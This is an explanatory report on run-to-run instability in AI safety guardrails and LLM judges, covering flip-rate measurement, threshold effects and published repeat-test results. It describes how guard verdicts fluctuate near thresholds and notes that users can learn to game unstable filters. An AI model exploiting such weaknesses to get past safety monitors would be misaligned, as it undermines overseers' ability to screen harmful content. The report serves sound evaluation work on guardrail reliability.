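# Why safety guardrails give different verdicts on the same input, and how to measure it

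## What a guardrail is and what counts as an unstable verdict

A guardrail is a component that screens text entering or leaving an AI system and decides whether it may proceed. Companies use guardrails on chatbots and AI agents to stop abusive requests, attempts to override the system's rules and leaks of personal data. Many guardrails do not always make the same decision about the same text. *Production Guardrails for AI*, a guide from the vendor Galileo, gives a hypothetical example in which a filter blocks the request "I need investment advice", allows it when the user refreshes the page, and blocks it again after another refresh. Galileo warns that users will learn to game such a system. Researchers who resend identical inputs to working guardrails do find that the decision changes for some of them.

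### From request to verdict

A guardrail can check the user's request before it reaches the main model (an input guard) or the main model's reply before it reaches the user (an output guard). *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, describes both and notes that some products use only one. Some guard models can also assess the request and the reply in a single call.

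Whatever its position, the guardrail first builds the model's input by inserting the user's text into a template, which is often much longer than the text. NVIDIA's template for one of its guard models contains a list of 23 categories of unsafe content, markers for the start and end of the conversation, and an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The model's input is the whole filled-in template, so editing the template changes the input even when the user's text stays the same.

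The model then processes this input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token that could come next, it computes a logit, a raw number that is higher for more likely tokens. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities. If the only possible answers are "unsafe" and "safe", and d is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This probability is 0.5 when the logits are equal and 0.70 when d is about 0.85.

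Some guardrails use that probability directly as a score. Others have the model write out an answer token by token, and then two more settings matter. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token; at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. The seed is the starting number for the random-number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same random draws. The operator of a guardrail can usually choose the temperature and sometimes the seed. On a hosted service, the operator has much less control over the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. Which requests are in the batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment, and this can slightly change the computed numbers.

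If the model has written an answer, code must parse it to find the decision. Artificial Analysis ran guard models that reply in compact JSON, in words such as "harmful" and "unharmful", or with a yes or no, and converted every reply to safe or unsafe. Parsing can fail, for instance when the model breaks the expected format. The guardrail must then default to either letting the text being checked through (failing open) or blocking it (failing closed).

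The last part is the threshold, the score at which the verdict changes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, used a published recipe with two thresholds. A message goes to human review if its probability of harm is 0.35 or more, and is blocked if it is 0.70 or more. A separate severity rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block. Under the probability rule alone, a rise from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the verdict from review to block, while an equal rise from 0.91 to 0.93 changes nothing. The score and the verdict need separate names because the score can vary on every run without changing the verdict, and users see only the verdict.

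### The main designs

The simplest design is a classifier that returns a probability. *Deepset*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for its any-guardrail software library, describes one that labels text as legitimate or as a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The library reports the probability of injection in one field and the verdict in another. The verdict is to block when injection is the more probable of the two labels, so the threshold is in effect 0.5. Because the classifier doesn't generate text, there are no token choices to randomise and no answer to parse.

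Some guard models write a label instead of returning a score. *WildGuard*, also in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a model that answers three questions in text: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. The library leaves the score field empty because the model produces only yes or no. If the code cannot find the verdict it needs, the guardrail blocks. Without a score, an operator who sees a single "harmful" can't tell whether the verdict was nearly certain or close to a coin toss, and has to run the text again to find out how stable it is.

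Other guards reason before giving a verdict. With *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator supplies a written policy, and the model writes out its reasoning about the text and ends with VIOLATION or SAFE. It also gives no score, and a reply without a readable verdict leads to a block. The reasoning may differ between runs, which gives the verdict more chances to change. How much the verdict depends on the reasoning is open to doubt. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier with no reasoning step performed about as well as a far larger reasoning guard.

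An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is prompted for a verdict but was not trained specifically as a filter. Li and colleagues tested five judges, two from OpenAI's GPT family and three GLM models. The platform they used did not return token probabilities, so they had each judge write a probability in its answer. This number looks the same in a log as a classifier's score, but it is generated text, so anything that makes the text vary can also change the number.

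The newest design in the evidence is the typed decision model. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a text or data record, together with questions whose possible answers the caller has fixed in advance, and returns a probability for every answer but no free text. The best-known example is TypeSafe AI's Jev, which the company's founder announced in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls it the company's first public model. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev takes three kinds of question. A Choice picks from a list of options, a Score rates the text on a scale, and a Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns a number from 0 to 1. The guardrail recipe that Li and colleagues used comes from TypeSafe and consists of four Nouls, on jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, plus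 one Score for severity.

According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a generating model needs one pass through its network for each token it writes, and code has to reconstruct a probability for each option from the token probabilities. A typed decision model gives the option probabilities in one pass, but its output can still vary on the same input. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which 4 of 510 Jev labels changed on an identical repeat.

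A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes on the way to its output. It can use the activations of a model that is already running, and it gives a verdict without waiting for any text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) applies the idea to a reasoning guard and finds that the guard's internal state before it writes a word predicts its final decision.

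Chat models are also trained to refuse some requests themselves. These refusals work as a built-in filter, but they have no threshold or verdict field, so anyone counting them must first classify the replies. A refusal has much the same effect on the user as a block, and it can be hard to tell from outside which of the two happened.

### What counts as instability

Run-to-run instability means that the same model version, under the same settings, gives different verdicts on the same text. The text is the whole assembled input, including the template. The settings are what the operator chooses, such as the temperature and the thresholds. The batch, the timing and any random draws for which the operator has not fixed a seed can still differ between runs, so they are possible causes when a verdict changes.

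Sensitivity to rewording is a separate weakness, since a guardrail may consistently block one phrasing of a request and consistently allow another. Rewording a request and repeating it unchanged can affect verdicts to very different degrees. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports a similar difference for typed decision models that picked the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7 to 12.9% of verdicts for the strongest models and 38.6% for a small one. When Subramanian sent unchanged requests again to five hosted models, 96 to 100% of the verdicts stayed the same. The models were judging quality rather than filtering for safety, and there were only 50 requests per model, but an experimenter who mixed the two kinds of test would badly misjudge how steady the models are.

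*JevOut* (2026), a study of how added context can redirect Jev's choices, shows how to separate the effect of context from chance variation. The experimenters took 100 cases in which extra context had led Jev to a wrong answer. They sent the original input and the input with the context ten more times each, with the wording unchanged. Most of the redirections recurred, so chance alone does not explain them. The requests bypassed the local cache, a store of earlier replies. A cache returns the first answer every time, so any guardrail tested through one will appear perfectly stable.

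Disagreement between models does not count as an unstable verdict either, because two guardrails can disagree about a request while each gives the same verdict every time. When Li and colleagues sent the same 100 harmless requests to several systems, Jev flagged 27 of them and the judge GLM-5.2 flagged 9.

A change of version is harder to rule out, because a vendor can replace a model without changing its name. If a request passes on Monday and fails on Friday, the guardrail may be unstable, or the vendor may have replaced it. For this reason, Li and colleagues used a fixed version of every system they tested. When the version is unknown, different verdicts a few minutes apart are better evidence of instability than different verdicts weeks apart.

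*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) distinguishes non-deterministic from stochastic processes, which helps in sorting the causes of unstable verdicts. A process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. A stochastic process is a non-deterministic process whose outcomes can be described by probability theory. Random token choice at a known temperature is stochastic because the odds can be calculated from the model's logits. A verdict that depends on which other requests reached the server at the same moment is non-deterministic, but the odds may be unknown. The paper's own example is PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that chooses how to execute code fastest while running it.

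Their paper is mainly about training, where the same procedure can produce different models, and treats a finished model as deterministic. That assumption holds for the model as a mathematical function, but not for a deployed guardrail, which also includes the sampling, the server and the surrounding software.

### The block probability

We can describe an unstable guardrail by its block probability, q, which is the chance that it blocks a given input on any one run. If it blocks the input in 18 of 20 runs, the estimate of q is 0.9.

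From q follows the flip rate, the share of pairs of identical runs whose verdicts differ. Suppose for now that the guardrail either blocks or allows, and that one run does not influence the next. The first run blocks and the second allows with probability q(1−q). The first allows and the second blocks with probability (1−q)q. Either way the verdicts differ, so

flip rate = 2q(1−q).

The flip rate is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.5, and it is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1. At q = 0.9 it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a text that the guardrail blocks nine times in ten still gets two different verdicts in almost a fifth of paired runs. Neither q nor the flip rate measures correctness, since a guardrail that blocks a harmless recipe on every run has a flip rate of 0 but is wrong every time.

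If a guardrail has a third verdict, such as review, two runs agree when both allow, both review or both block. The flip rate is then 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three verdicts. If the probabilities are 0.2 for allow, 0.5 for review and 0.3 for block, the flip rate is 1 − (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09) = 0.62, which is above the two-verdict maximum of 0.5.

The flip rate for a whole test set is the average over its inputs, so it doesn't show how instability is distributed among them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also defines its measure as the chance that two independent runs on one input disagree, and reports a value of 0.025 on text. That figure would arise if 5% of inputs had a 50% chance of being blocked on each run and the rest never changed, which would make a few texts wholly unpredictable. It would also arise if every input had a block probability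 of about 0.013, in which case any text would occasionally be blocked unexpectedly.

The distinction in Cooper and colleagues also limits an estimate of q to the conditions under which it was measured. If verdicts depend on server load, a q measured on a quiet night may not hold on a busy afternoon, and runs close together may not be independent.

Ordinary users experience instability as a block they cannot explain or predict. If a user appeals and the text passes when a reviewer reruns it, the reviewer cannot tell whether the first verdict was a mistake or one of two verdicts the guardrail gives for that text. Auditors may be unable to reproduce a decision they find in a log. Evaluators who compare guardrails or test attacks on them can mistake a random flip for a real effect. In two of their tasks, Li and colleagues guarded against this by sending every clean message twice more, unchanged.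 They gave no weight to an attack that changed fewer verdicts than the repeats did.

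## How often guardrails change their verdicts

The clearest published measurement of unstable verdicts comes from Li and colleagues, who repeated queries as a safeguard for their attack tests. For the moderation task, they used 200 requests from the public test set JailbreakBench, half harmful and half harmless. For phishing detection, they used 200 emails. They submitted each text twice more after the first query, so comparing each repeat verdict with the first gives 400 comparisons per system on each task.

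The results are therefore flip rates. The moderation verdicts were pass, review, block and support, which routes messages that suggest a risk of self-harm to a support path. Any move between these four counted as a change. The phishing verdict had only two values.

| System | Moderation flip rate (95% interval) | Phishing flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% (0.3–2.0) | 0% (0–0) |
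| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% (5.0–10.2) | 4.0% (2.2–6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% (3.5–7.7) | 5.2% (3.3–7.5) |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% (3.5–8.3) | 3.3% (1.8–5.0) |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% (2.8–7.0) | 3.5% (1.8–5.5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% (6.1–11.4) | 1.5% (0.5–2.8) |
| Llama Guard 3 | not repeated | 0% (0–0) |

On moderation, Jev's verdict changed in 4 of 400 comparisons, although its severity score changed on most repeats. GPT-6 Astra's verdict changed in 30. The paper's text gives a range of 4.0 to 8.6% for the LLM judges' rate of changed verdicts, but all three GLM judges were below 4.0% on phishing. The published rates combine harmful and harmless texts, so they don't show whether the changes mainly let harmful texts through or blocked harmless ones.

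The intervals are probably too narrow. They assume 400 independent comparisons, but both repeats of a text are compared with the same first verdict. If that verdict was the odd one out, both repeats will differ from it. At worst, the 400 comparisons carry only as much information as 200, and the intervals should be about 40% wider. Jev's advantage over every LLM judge on moderation would hold after that correction, but the ranking among the LLM judges would not. GLM-5.1 had the highest flip rate of the five on moderation and the lowest on phishing, so an operator could not assume that the steadiest judge on one task would be the steadiest on another.

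The intervals for rates of zero also need correcting. Li and colleagues computed them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed results. If those results contain no changes, neither will the new samples, so the interval can't extend above zero. A common rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 comparisons and 1.5% for 200 texts. Jev and Llama Guard 3 may therefore occasionally change a phishing verdict.

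The team reached all five LLM judges through one commercial relay, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. The paper lists no temperature, seed or other sampling setting for them, and describes each system only as running in its default configuration. The rates therefore describe how these judges behave for a customer of that relay. They don't show how much of the instability came from random token choice, or how much would remain at temperature 0. Llama Guard 3 differed from the judges in design and also ran on the team's own hardware. It gave the same verdict on every repeat, including on the 48% of phishing emails that it missed.

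### Jev on other tasks

Several other teams have sent Jev the same request more than once, mostly when using it to judge the quality or correctness of answers. Their results show that how often Jev changes its verdict can differ from the 1% measured on moderation.

The lowest reported rates are close to zero. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports no changed decisions across 96 repeated requests, and the test that Tang and Zheng cite had 4 changes in 510. *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026) reports that 7 of 324 groups of identical requests received more than one verdict on 29 September 2026, compared with 1 of 192 groups the next day. The two days used different inputs, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the service became more consistent.

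The same study also tested Liquid, a second decision-model service. On the second day, Liquid returned identical probabilities for repeated requests sent between two minutes and half an hour apart. The experimenters could not tell whether the model computes the same numbers every time or the service returned cached results.

Jev's labels changed more often on legal documents. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had it label 30 items three times each, under four versions of the request. Depending on the version, 2.2 to 4.4% of the pairs of runs disagreed, which means the label changed on one or two items. Gemini-3.5-Flash, a general-purpose model, had a rate of 4.4% in one version of the same task and 10% in another. Thirty items are too few to establish that Jev is less stable on legal text than on moderation, but these results don't support assuming a 1% rate everywhere.

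Verdicts may also change more often when more time passes between runs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared two rounds of data collection on 350 answer-comparison tasks and found that 7 decisions (2%) changed, while none changed in its 96 direct repeats. Chance could explain the difference, since a true rate of 2% would produce no changes in 96 trials about one time in seven. The service may also have changed between the rounds.

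### LLM judges at temperature 0

The relay experiment doesn't show whether LLM judges would be steady without random token choice. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, comes closer to answering this. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, running each judging task ten times with an identical prompt. It set the temperature to 0 for models that accepted that setting and used the default for the rest. The safety and toxicity tasks used 100 texts from each of four public datasets. One of these is the WildGuard dataset, not the guard model of the same name described earlier.

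The judges answered each task in two ways. On the binary scale they chose between two labels, such as safe and unsafe. On the graded scale they gave a number from 1 to 5. These are the average rates of change over the nine judges:

| Dataset | Binary scale | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| AEGIS | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| ToxiGen | 5.1% | 1.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages count. One caption describes the rate of "any verdict change" across the ten trials, which suggests the share of texts whose verdict changed at least once. The paper's worked example counts trials instead. Five texts with ten trials each make 50 trials, and one of them differs from the first verdict, so the rate is 1/50, or 2%. Because the example compares this 2% with the range found for the real judges, counting trials is the better-supported reading.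 Under that reading, the percentages are flip rates and can be compared with those of Li and colleagues.

If 6.4% were the share of texts with at least one change, the flip rate would be only about 1 to 3.5%, depending on how evenly the runs on those texts were split. A smaller inconsistency is that, according to another caption, the team did not measure repeats on WildGuard, although the detailed results include them. The pattern also holds without WildGuard, because the rates on AEGIS, a second set of safety texts, are higher on both scales.

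The graded scale looks about two to five times as stable, but the counting rule explains at least part of that. A graded verdict counted as changed only if it moved by two or more places, or from the midpoint to one of the ends. A move from 3 to 4 did not count, although it would change the decision from allow to block for an operator who blocks everything rated 4 or higher. The graded rates therefore understate how often such an operator's decisions would change.

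The rate varied more between judges than between datasets. Averaged over all six datasets in the study, which also covered AI-written text and political answers, it ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. Grok-4.1 without reasoning had a rate of 3.1%. Comparing the two Grok models is the closest the data comes to testing whether writing out reasoning makes verdicts less consistent. The difference is large, but this is only one pair of models, and GPT-5.2, which ran with reasoning off, had a higher rate than either Gemini model with reasoning on. The paper does not list which models accepted temperature 0, so some of the difference could come from sampling settings.

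The researchers deliberately chose difficult texts, which raises the rates. In some of their other tests, they challenged the judges' verdicts. When they repeated some of those tests on an ordinary sample from WildGuard, most rates fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. They did not publish a matching figure for plain repeats. Real traffic contains many easy requests, so an operator should expect an average below 6.4%, but the study doesn't show how far below.

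The team also tested whether a trivial change to the prompt affects verdicts more than repeating it exactly. They added a new random 64-character string to the instructions each time and told the judge to ignore it. On WildGuard's binary scale, the rate of changed verdicts rose from 6.4% to 10.7%. Including a timestamp or request number in a guardrail's prompt makes a similar change on every call.

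### A commercial moderation service

Most published repeat tests cover filters that researchers assembled from models themselves. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a ready-made commercial product, Tuteliq Detect, which screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. The consulting company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study. The test set contained 2,332 synthetic messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. About half were harmless, but many of these, such as a bank's genuine warning about a scam, closely resembled harmful messages.

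Tuzhykov sent the whole set through the live service three times in a row on 12 October 2026. The service returned the same release name each time, and no call failed. A message counted as flagged if the service recommended acting on it, for instance by sending it to a moderator. The decision changed between runs for 74 messages, or 3.2%.

This 3.2% is an any-change rate, the share of inputs whose verdict changes at least once in a given number of runs. It isn't directly comparable to a flip rate, but with three runs and two possible verdicts it can be converted exactly. When the runs on a message disagree, two match and one differs, so two of the three pairs disagree. The flip rate is therefore two-thirds of 3.2%, or 2.1%. The gap between the two measures widens with more runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, reports an any-change rate of 32%, but for a chat model's refusals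 across 20 combinations of seed and temperature.

The 2.1% flip rate lies between Jev's and the LLM judges' rates on moderation, but the messages were different, and Tuzhykov had deliberately made many of the harmless ones hard to classify. The result still shows that a commercial filter can give different decisions on the same message on the same day under one release name. Summary figures also changed. On English text, the share of harmful messages that the service caught in a category moved by up to 3.4 percentage points between runs, or about four messages out of roughly 120.

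### What a steady average can hide

Many evaluations repeat a whole test and report how much the overall accuracy changed. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a wide range of filters, running each one five times on 2,200 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) and 600 ordinary answers. It scored the filters by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right.

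F1 did not vary, to two decimal places, for eight purpose-built guard models, including WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard, or for two hosted services, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Llama Guard 4's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points on reasoning traces and zero on answers. The standard deviation was between 0.07 and 0.75 points for general-purpose models prompted as judges, and between 0.22 and 0.84 points for the team's own two guard models, which write an analysis before their verdict.

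An unchanged F1 does not prove that the verdicts stayed the same. If TP is the number of harmful texts a filter catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of harmless texts it flags, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is calculated only from totals, so it can stay the same when individual verdicts change. Suppose a filter checks 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Its F1 is 160/190, or about 0.84. In the next run, it misses 6 harmful texts that it caught before and catches 6 that it missed before. It also stops flagging 2 harmless texts and starts flagging 2 others. F1 is unchanged, but 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) are different.

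Changed verdicts can largely cancel out in overall scores. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 7 of Jev's decisions changed between rounds, but its accuracy changed by only one item. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of when chat models refuse encoded requests, found that verdicts flipped on 1.0 to 4.3% of cases between runs at temperature 0. Its two summary measures moved by at most 0.06 and 0.05 over four to eight runs per model.

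Many verdicts can therefore change between runs even when the deviation in F1 is small. ReasoningShield-3B, the larger of the team's own guard models, had a deviation of 0.22 points on reasoning traces, which allows a rough estimate of its flip rate. At its level of accuracy, one changed verdict among 2,200 moves F1 by about 0.05 points, so a deviation of 0.22 corresponds to a net change of about 4.4 verdicts. If the verdicts vary independently, each one adds q(1−q), half its flip rate, to the variance of that net change. The variance is 4.4 squared, or about 19.4, and doubling it gives about 39 verdicts that would differ between two typical runs, a flip rate just under 2%. The same calculation for GPT-4o, with a deviation of about 0.5 points, gives roughly 7%, close to what Li and colleagues measured directly for newer GPT models. A standard deviation from only five runs is imprecise, so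 these estimates could easily be off by half.

The exact zeros are stronger evidence of stable verdicts than the small deviations are. Even one uncancelled change would show up in the second decimal place, so any changes must have balanced almost perfectly in all five runs. That could happen by luck for one guard model, but hardly for eight. Perspective's zero is weak evidence because it caught almost none of the harmful reasoning traces, and a filter that flags almost nothing will have a steady score. OpenAI's service flagged many of the traces, so its zero is informative.

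Li, Wang and colleagues call these guard models deterministic but list a temperature of 1.0 for them, at which a model that writes its label would normally choose tokens at random. Sampling was probably off. In Transformers, the software library that ran these models, the temperature has no effect unless the user switches sampling on. If sampling was off, the zeros show that these models repeat their verdicts under that setting on one team's hardware, and an operator who switched sampling on could not count on the same result.

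*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) covers more systems but also reports averages. It tested 33 filters and general-purpose models from 17 developers, and ran the content-moderation part five times on 1,400 requests and 1,300 replies. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service varied by no more than about 0.1 points either way, which fits the zero in the five-run F1 test. Five verdicts per text would be enough to calculate every system's flip rate, but the published leaderboard gives an interval for each overall rate, not the number of texts whose verdict changed.

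### Comparing the designs

The best-supported difference is between Jev and the LLM judges on moderation, because Li and colleagues gave them the same texts, questions and thresholds. The LLM judges changed their verdicts roughly five to nine times as often as Jev. However, the study compared one typed decision model with five judges behind one relay, and it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the relay or the default sampling settings. On phishing, Jev again changed its verdicts less often than the LLM judges, but the difference between Jev and GLM-5.1 is small enough to be chance.

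Purpose-built guard models that return a short label also appear steadier than LLM judges. Llama Guard 3 had no verdict changes in 400 phishing comparisons, while the LLM judges had 6 to 21, and the five-run F1 results suggest the same pattern for several other models. In both studies, the researchers ran the guard models on machines they controlled, so the results don't show that Llama Guard 3 would be equally steady on a busy shared server. The data also can't rank it against Jev, since neither changed any phishing verdicts.

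Guards that write out reasoning probably have flip rates closer to those of LLM judges. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had a flip rate of 2.5%, the estimate for ReasoningShield-3B is similar, and Grok-4.1 changed its verdicts much more often with reasoning than without it. These figures come from different texts and settings, so they are only weak evidence for this pattern and a poor basis for ranking the guards. A steady filter tested on hard texts can have a higher flip rate than an unsteady one tested on easy texts. The 6.4% at temperature 0 in *Jagged Judges* shows that LLM judges still change their verdicts when most of the randomness in token choice should be gone. It does not show that setting the temperature to 0 fails to help, because the texts were harder than JailbreakBench's and the models were different.

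Two or three runs per text are also too few to show how the instability is distributed across the texts. If a filter blocks a message once in three runs, its probability of blocking that message could plausibly be 0.1 or 0.7.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies sent the same texts to a hosted commercial filter at quiet and busy hours and compared the verdicts one by one. Tuzhykov's three runs used test messages on a single day, and how busy the service was is unknown. BELLS-O sent requests to locally run models one at a time for its timed measurements, so those requests could not share a batch with other customers' requests. The studies also provide little evidence about long conversations or AI agents' tool calls, where a guardrail has much more text to process before each verdict.

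## Why changes cluster near the decision threshold

A disturbance to a guardrail's score, whatever its cause, changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. The score must therefore move at least as far as its distance from the threshold. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a more general version of this rule for image classifiers, which choose the label with the highest score. If a disturbance changes which label is chosen, the original label's lead before the disturbance was no larger than the movement in its own score plus the largest movement in any other label's score. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

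### Score plus noise

To turn this rule into a flip rate, we need to know how far scores move. A simple model treats the score on each run as a fixed underlying score, s, plus random noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and each run draws its noise independently. If the guardrail blocks whenever the total reaches the threshold t, the block probability is

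q = Φ((s − t)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Take a threshold of 0.5 and a σ of 0.01. A text with an underlying score of 0.505 is half a standard deviation above the threshold, so noise pushes it below in about 31% of runs. Its flip rate is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 43%. The flip rate falls quickly as the score moves away from the threshold:

| Underlying score | Block probability | Flip rate |
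|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.505 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.510 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.520 | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.530 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.550 | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% |

A text with an underlying score of 0.55 would fall below the threshold about three times in ten million runs.

### The flip rate over many texts

Two runs on the same text disagree when the threshold lies between their two scores. For independent normal noise, the average gap between two scores is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The chance that this gap contains the threshold depends on how many texts have scores nearby, which we can express as a density, the share of texts per unit of score. If the density is roughly constant near the threshold, then

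overall flip rate ≈ 1.13 × σ × density at the threshold.

For example, if 2% of texts have underlying scores between 0.49 and 0.51, the density is 0.02/0.02 = 1. With a σ of 0.01, the overall flip rate is about 1.1%, and about 97% of the changes come from texts within 0.02 of the threshold. If a policy has two thresholds far apart, such as 0.35 for review and 0.70 for blocking, the overall flip rate is the sum of the flip rates at each threshold.

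The assumption that the noise is normal affects only the factor 1.13. If the noise has another shape, the average gap between two runs replaces 1.13σ. Independence matters more, because if runs close together share the same disturbance, the gap between them shrinks and a quick repeat test will underestimate the flip rate. The size of the noise can vary with the score, as long as it is similar for texts near the threshold. It probably does vary, since a change of 0.04 in the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits moves the probability by 0.01 when it is near 0.5, but by only about 0.002 when it is near 0.95.

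Because the density is part of the formula, a guardrail's flip rate depends on the texts as well as on the guardrail. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, stored the numbers of Laya, a small typed decision model, in a less precise format and counted the decisions that changed. The rate was 0.2% on items resembling Laya's training data and 2.2% on questions from public benchmarks, where its accuracy was close to chance. A model that is nearly guessing should have many near-ties, though the unfamiliar questions may also have produced larger disturbances. With coarser rounding, decisions with a smaller original margin between options were more likely to change. In a random pair of one changed and one unchanged decision, the changed one had the smaller margin about 91% of the time. These experiments altered the model, so they test the effect of a small disturbance and do not measure run-to-run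 instability.

### Testing the model on repeated runs

When Li and colleagues sent unchanged moderation requests to Jev again, its severity score changed on 75% of repeats, but the resulting action changed on only 1%. They explain that the policy responds to severity only when the score crosses 2, so smaller changes rarely matter. This result fits the threshold model but tests it only weakly, because crossing 2 matters only for messages that would otherwise go to review. Other messages would get the same action however much their severity score changed.

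Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, offer a cleaner comparison, because each verdict came directly from the probabilities they recorded. In one part of the study, Jev judged whether answers to chemistry questions met particular criteria. They ran the whole set five times on one day, and every reply was labeled with the same version of Jev. The verdict changed at least once for 2.9% of the answer-criterion pairs with one question format and 3.3% with another. The probabilities changed much more often, and only 4.2 to 35.8% of pairs, depending on the format, had identical probabilities in all five runs.

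Verdicts changed only on pairs whose mean probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. This mainly shows that Jev's probabilities change little between runs. If a verdict changes, at least one probability must be on each side of 0.5, so the mean will be close to 0.5 unless some probabilities move a lot. For example, four probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.2 would have a mean of 0.76, but nothing like that happened. The study also tested Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, which returned identical probabilities for every pair when given the same requests minutes later. In that test σ was zero, so even a text right at the threshold would have kept its verdict.

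The model also predicts an average flip rate of about 37% among texts whose verdict changes at least once in ten runs, whatever the values of σ and the density. The verdict changes if the threshold lies between the lowest and highest of the ten scores, which are 3.08σ apart on average, and dividing 1.13 by 3.08 gives 0.37. If instability instead came from rare errors that could affect any text, most affected texts would have one odd verdict in ten, a flip rate of 20%. If every affected text were equally likely to get either verdict on each run, the rate would be about 50%.

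*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) provides data to check this. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. The average flip rate was 4.9% across all pairs, but about 40% among the roughly one in eight whose verdict ever changed. Smaller pilot tests with the same judge and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 32 to 39%. These results are close to the prediction and well above what rare slips would produce. They don't prove the model, since other mixtures of steady and unsteady texts could give the same average. The judges could also declare a tie, which adds a second threshold.

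Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the noise in a small language model. When a model picks its most probable token, the choice changes if the gap between the two highest logits changes sign, so a gap of zero is the threshold. They processed the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them among the 1,405 where the gap was below 0.05.

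Their measurements also allow a rough check of the formula. The change in the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.0105. With normal noise and the observed density of small gaps, the formula predicts a different token at about 0.36% of positions. The observed rates were 0.19% in this test and 0.14% in another with the same model and number format. The prediction is the right order of magnitude but about double the observed rates. About half of the disturbances were exactly zero, and they tended to be smaller where the model was less certain. Both facts depart from the formula's assumptions about noise and would explain the overestimate.

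The same clustering appears outside AI. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examines a manufacturing rule that approves a process if its estimated capability reaches 1.33. Across 880 measured characteristics, the median flip rate was zero, but about 8% had flip rates above 20%. Flips were negligible when the estimate was more than about 0.5 from the threshold.

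### Whether an unstable near-tie is a fault

Some instability might be harmless if only close calls change. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) make this argument about LLM judges in *Safer or Luckier?* They asked 11 models to choose the safer of two chatbot replies at temperature 0, then repeated the task. The share of votes that changed ranged from zero for Mistral 8x7B to 5.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, and was below 2% for eight of the models. They argue that numerical noise can change a vote only if the judge's logits for the two choices were already similar. A changed vote may therefore just show that the judge rates the replies about equally safe.

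The repeat test counted votes and did not measure logits, but the evidence on clustering supports the premise. The conclusion is reasonable for comparing two chatbots over many replies, because near-ties go in both directions and mostly cancel out. The chatbots' overall win rates moved by less than one percentage point between runs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant still recommend repeating and averaging the runs, because chatbots on a leaderboard often differ by less than that.

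Each user of a guardrail gets a single verdict, not an average. If a request has an underlying score of 0.505, one user can get an answer while another is blocked for the same words, and neither can see that it was a close call. A guardrail that returned 0.505 every time would be just as uncertain, but it would treat both users alike. Sending close calls to human review would express the uncertainty better, although the edges of the review band are also thresholds.

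A score near the threshold also doesn't always mean that a text is about equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Under the policy that Li and colleagues used, review starts at a probability of 0.35, where the guardrail rates a text as almost twice as likely to be harmless as harmful. The verdict on such a text is unstable because the operator set the cut-off near its score.

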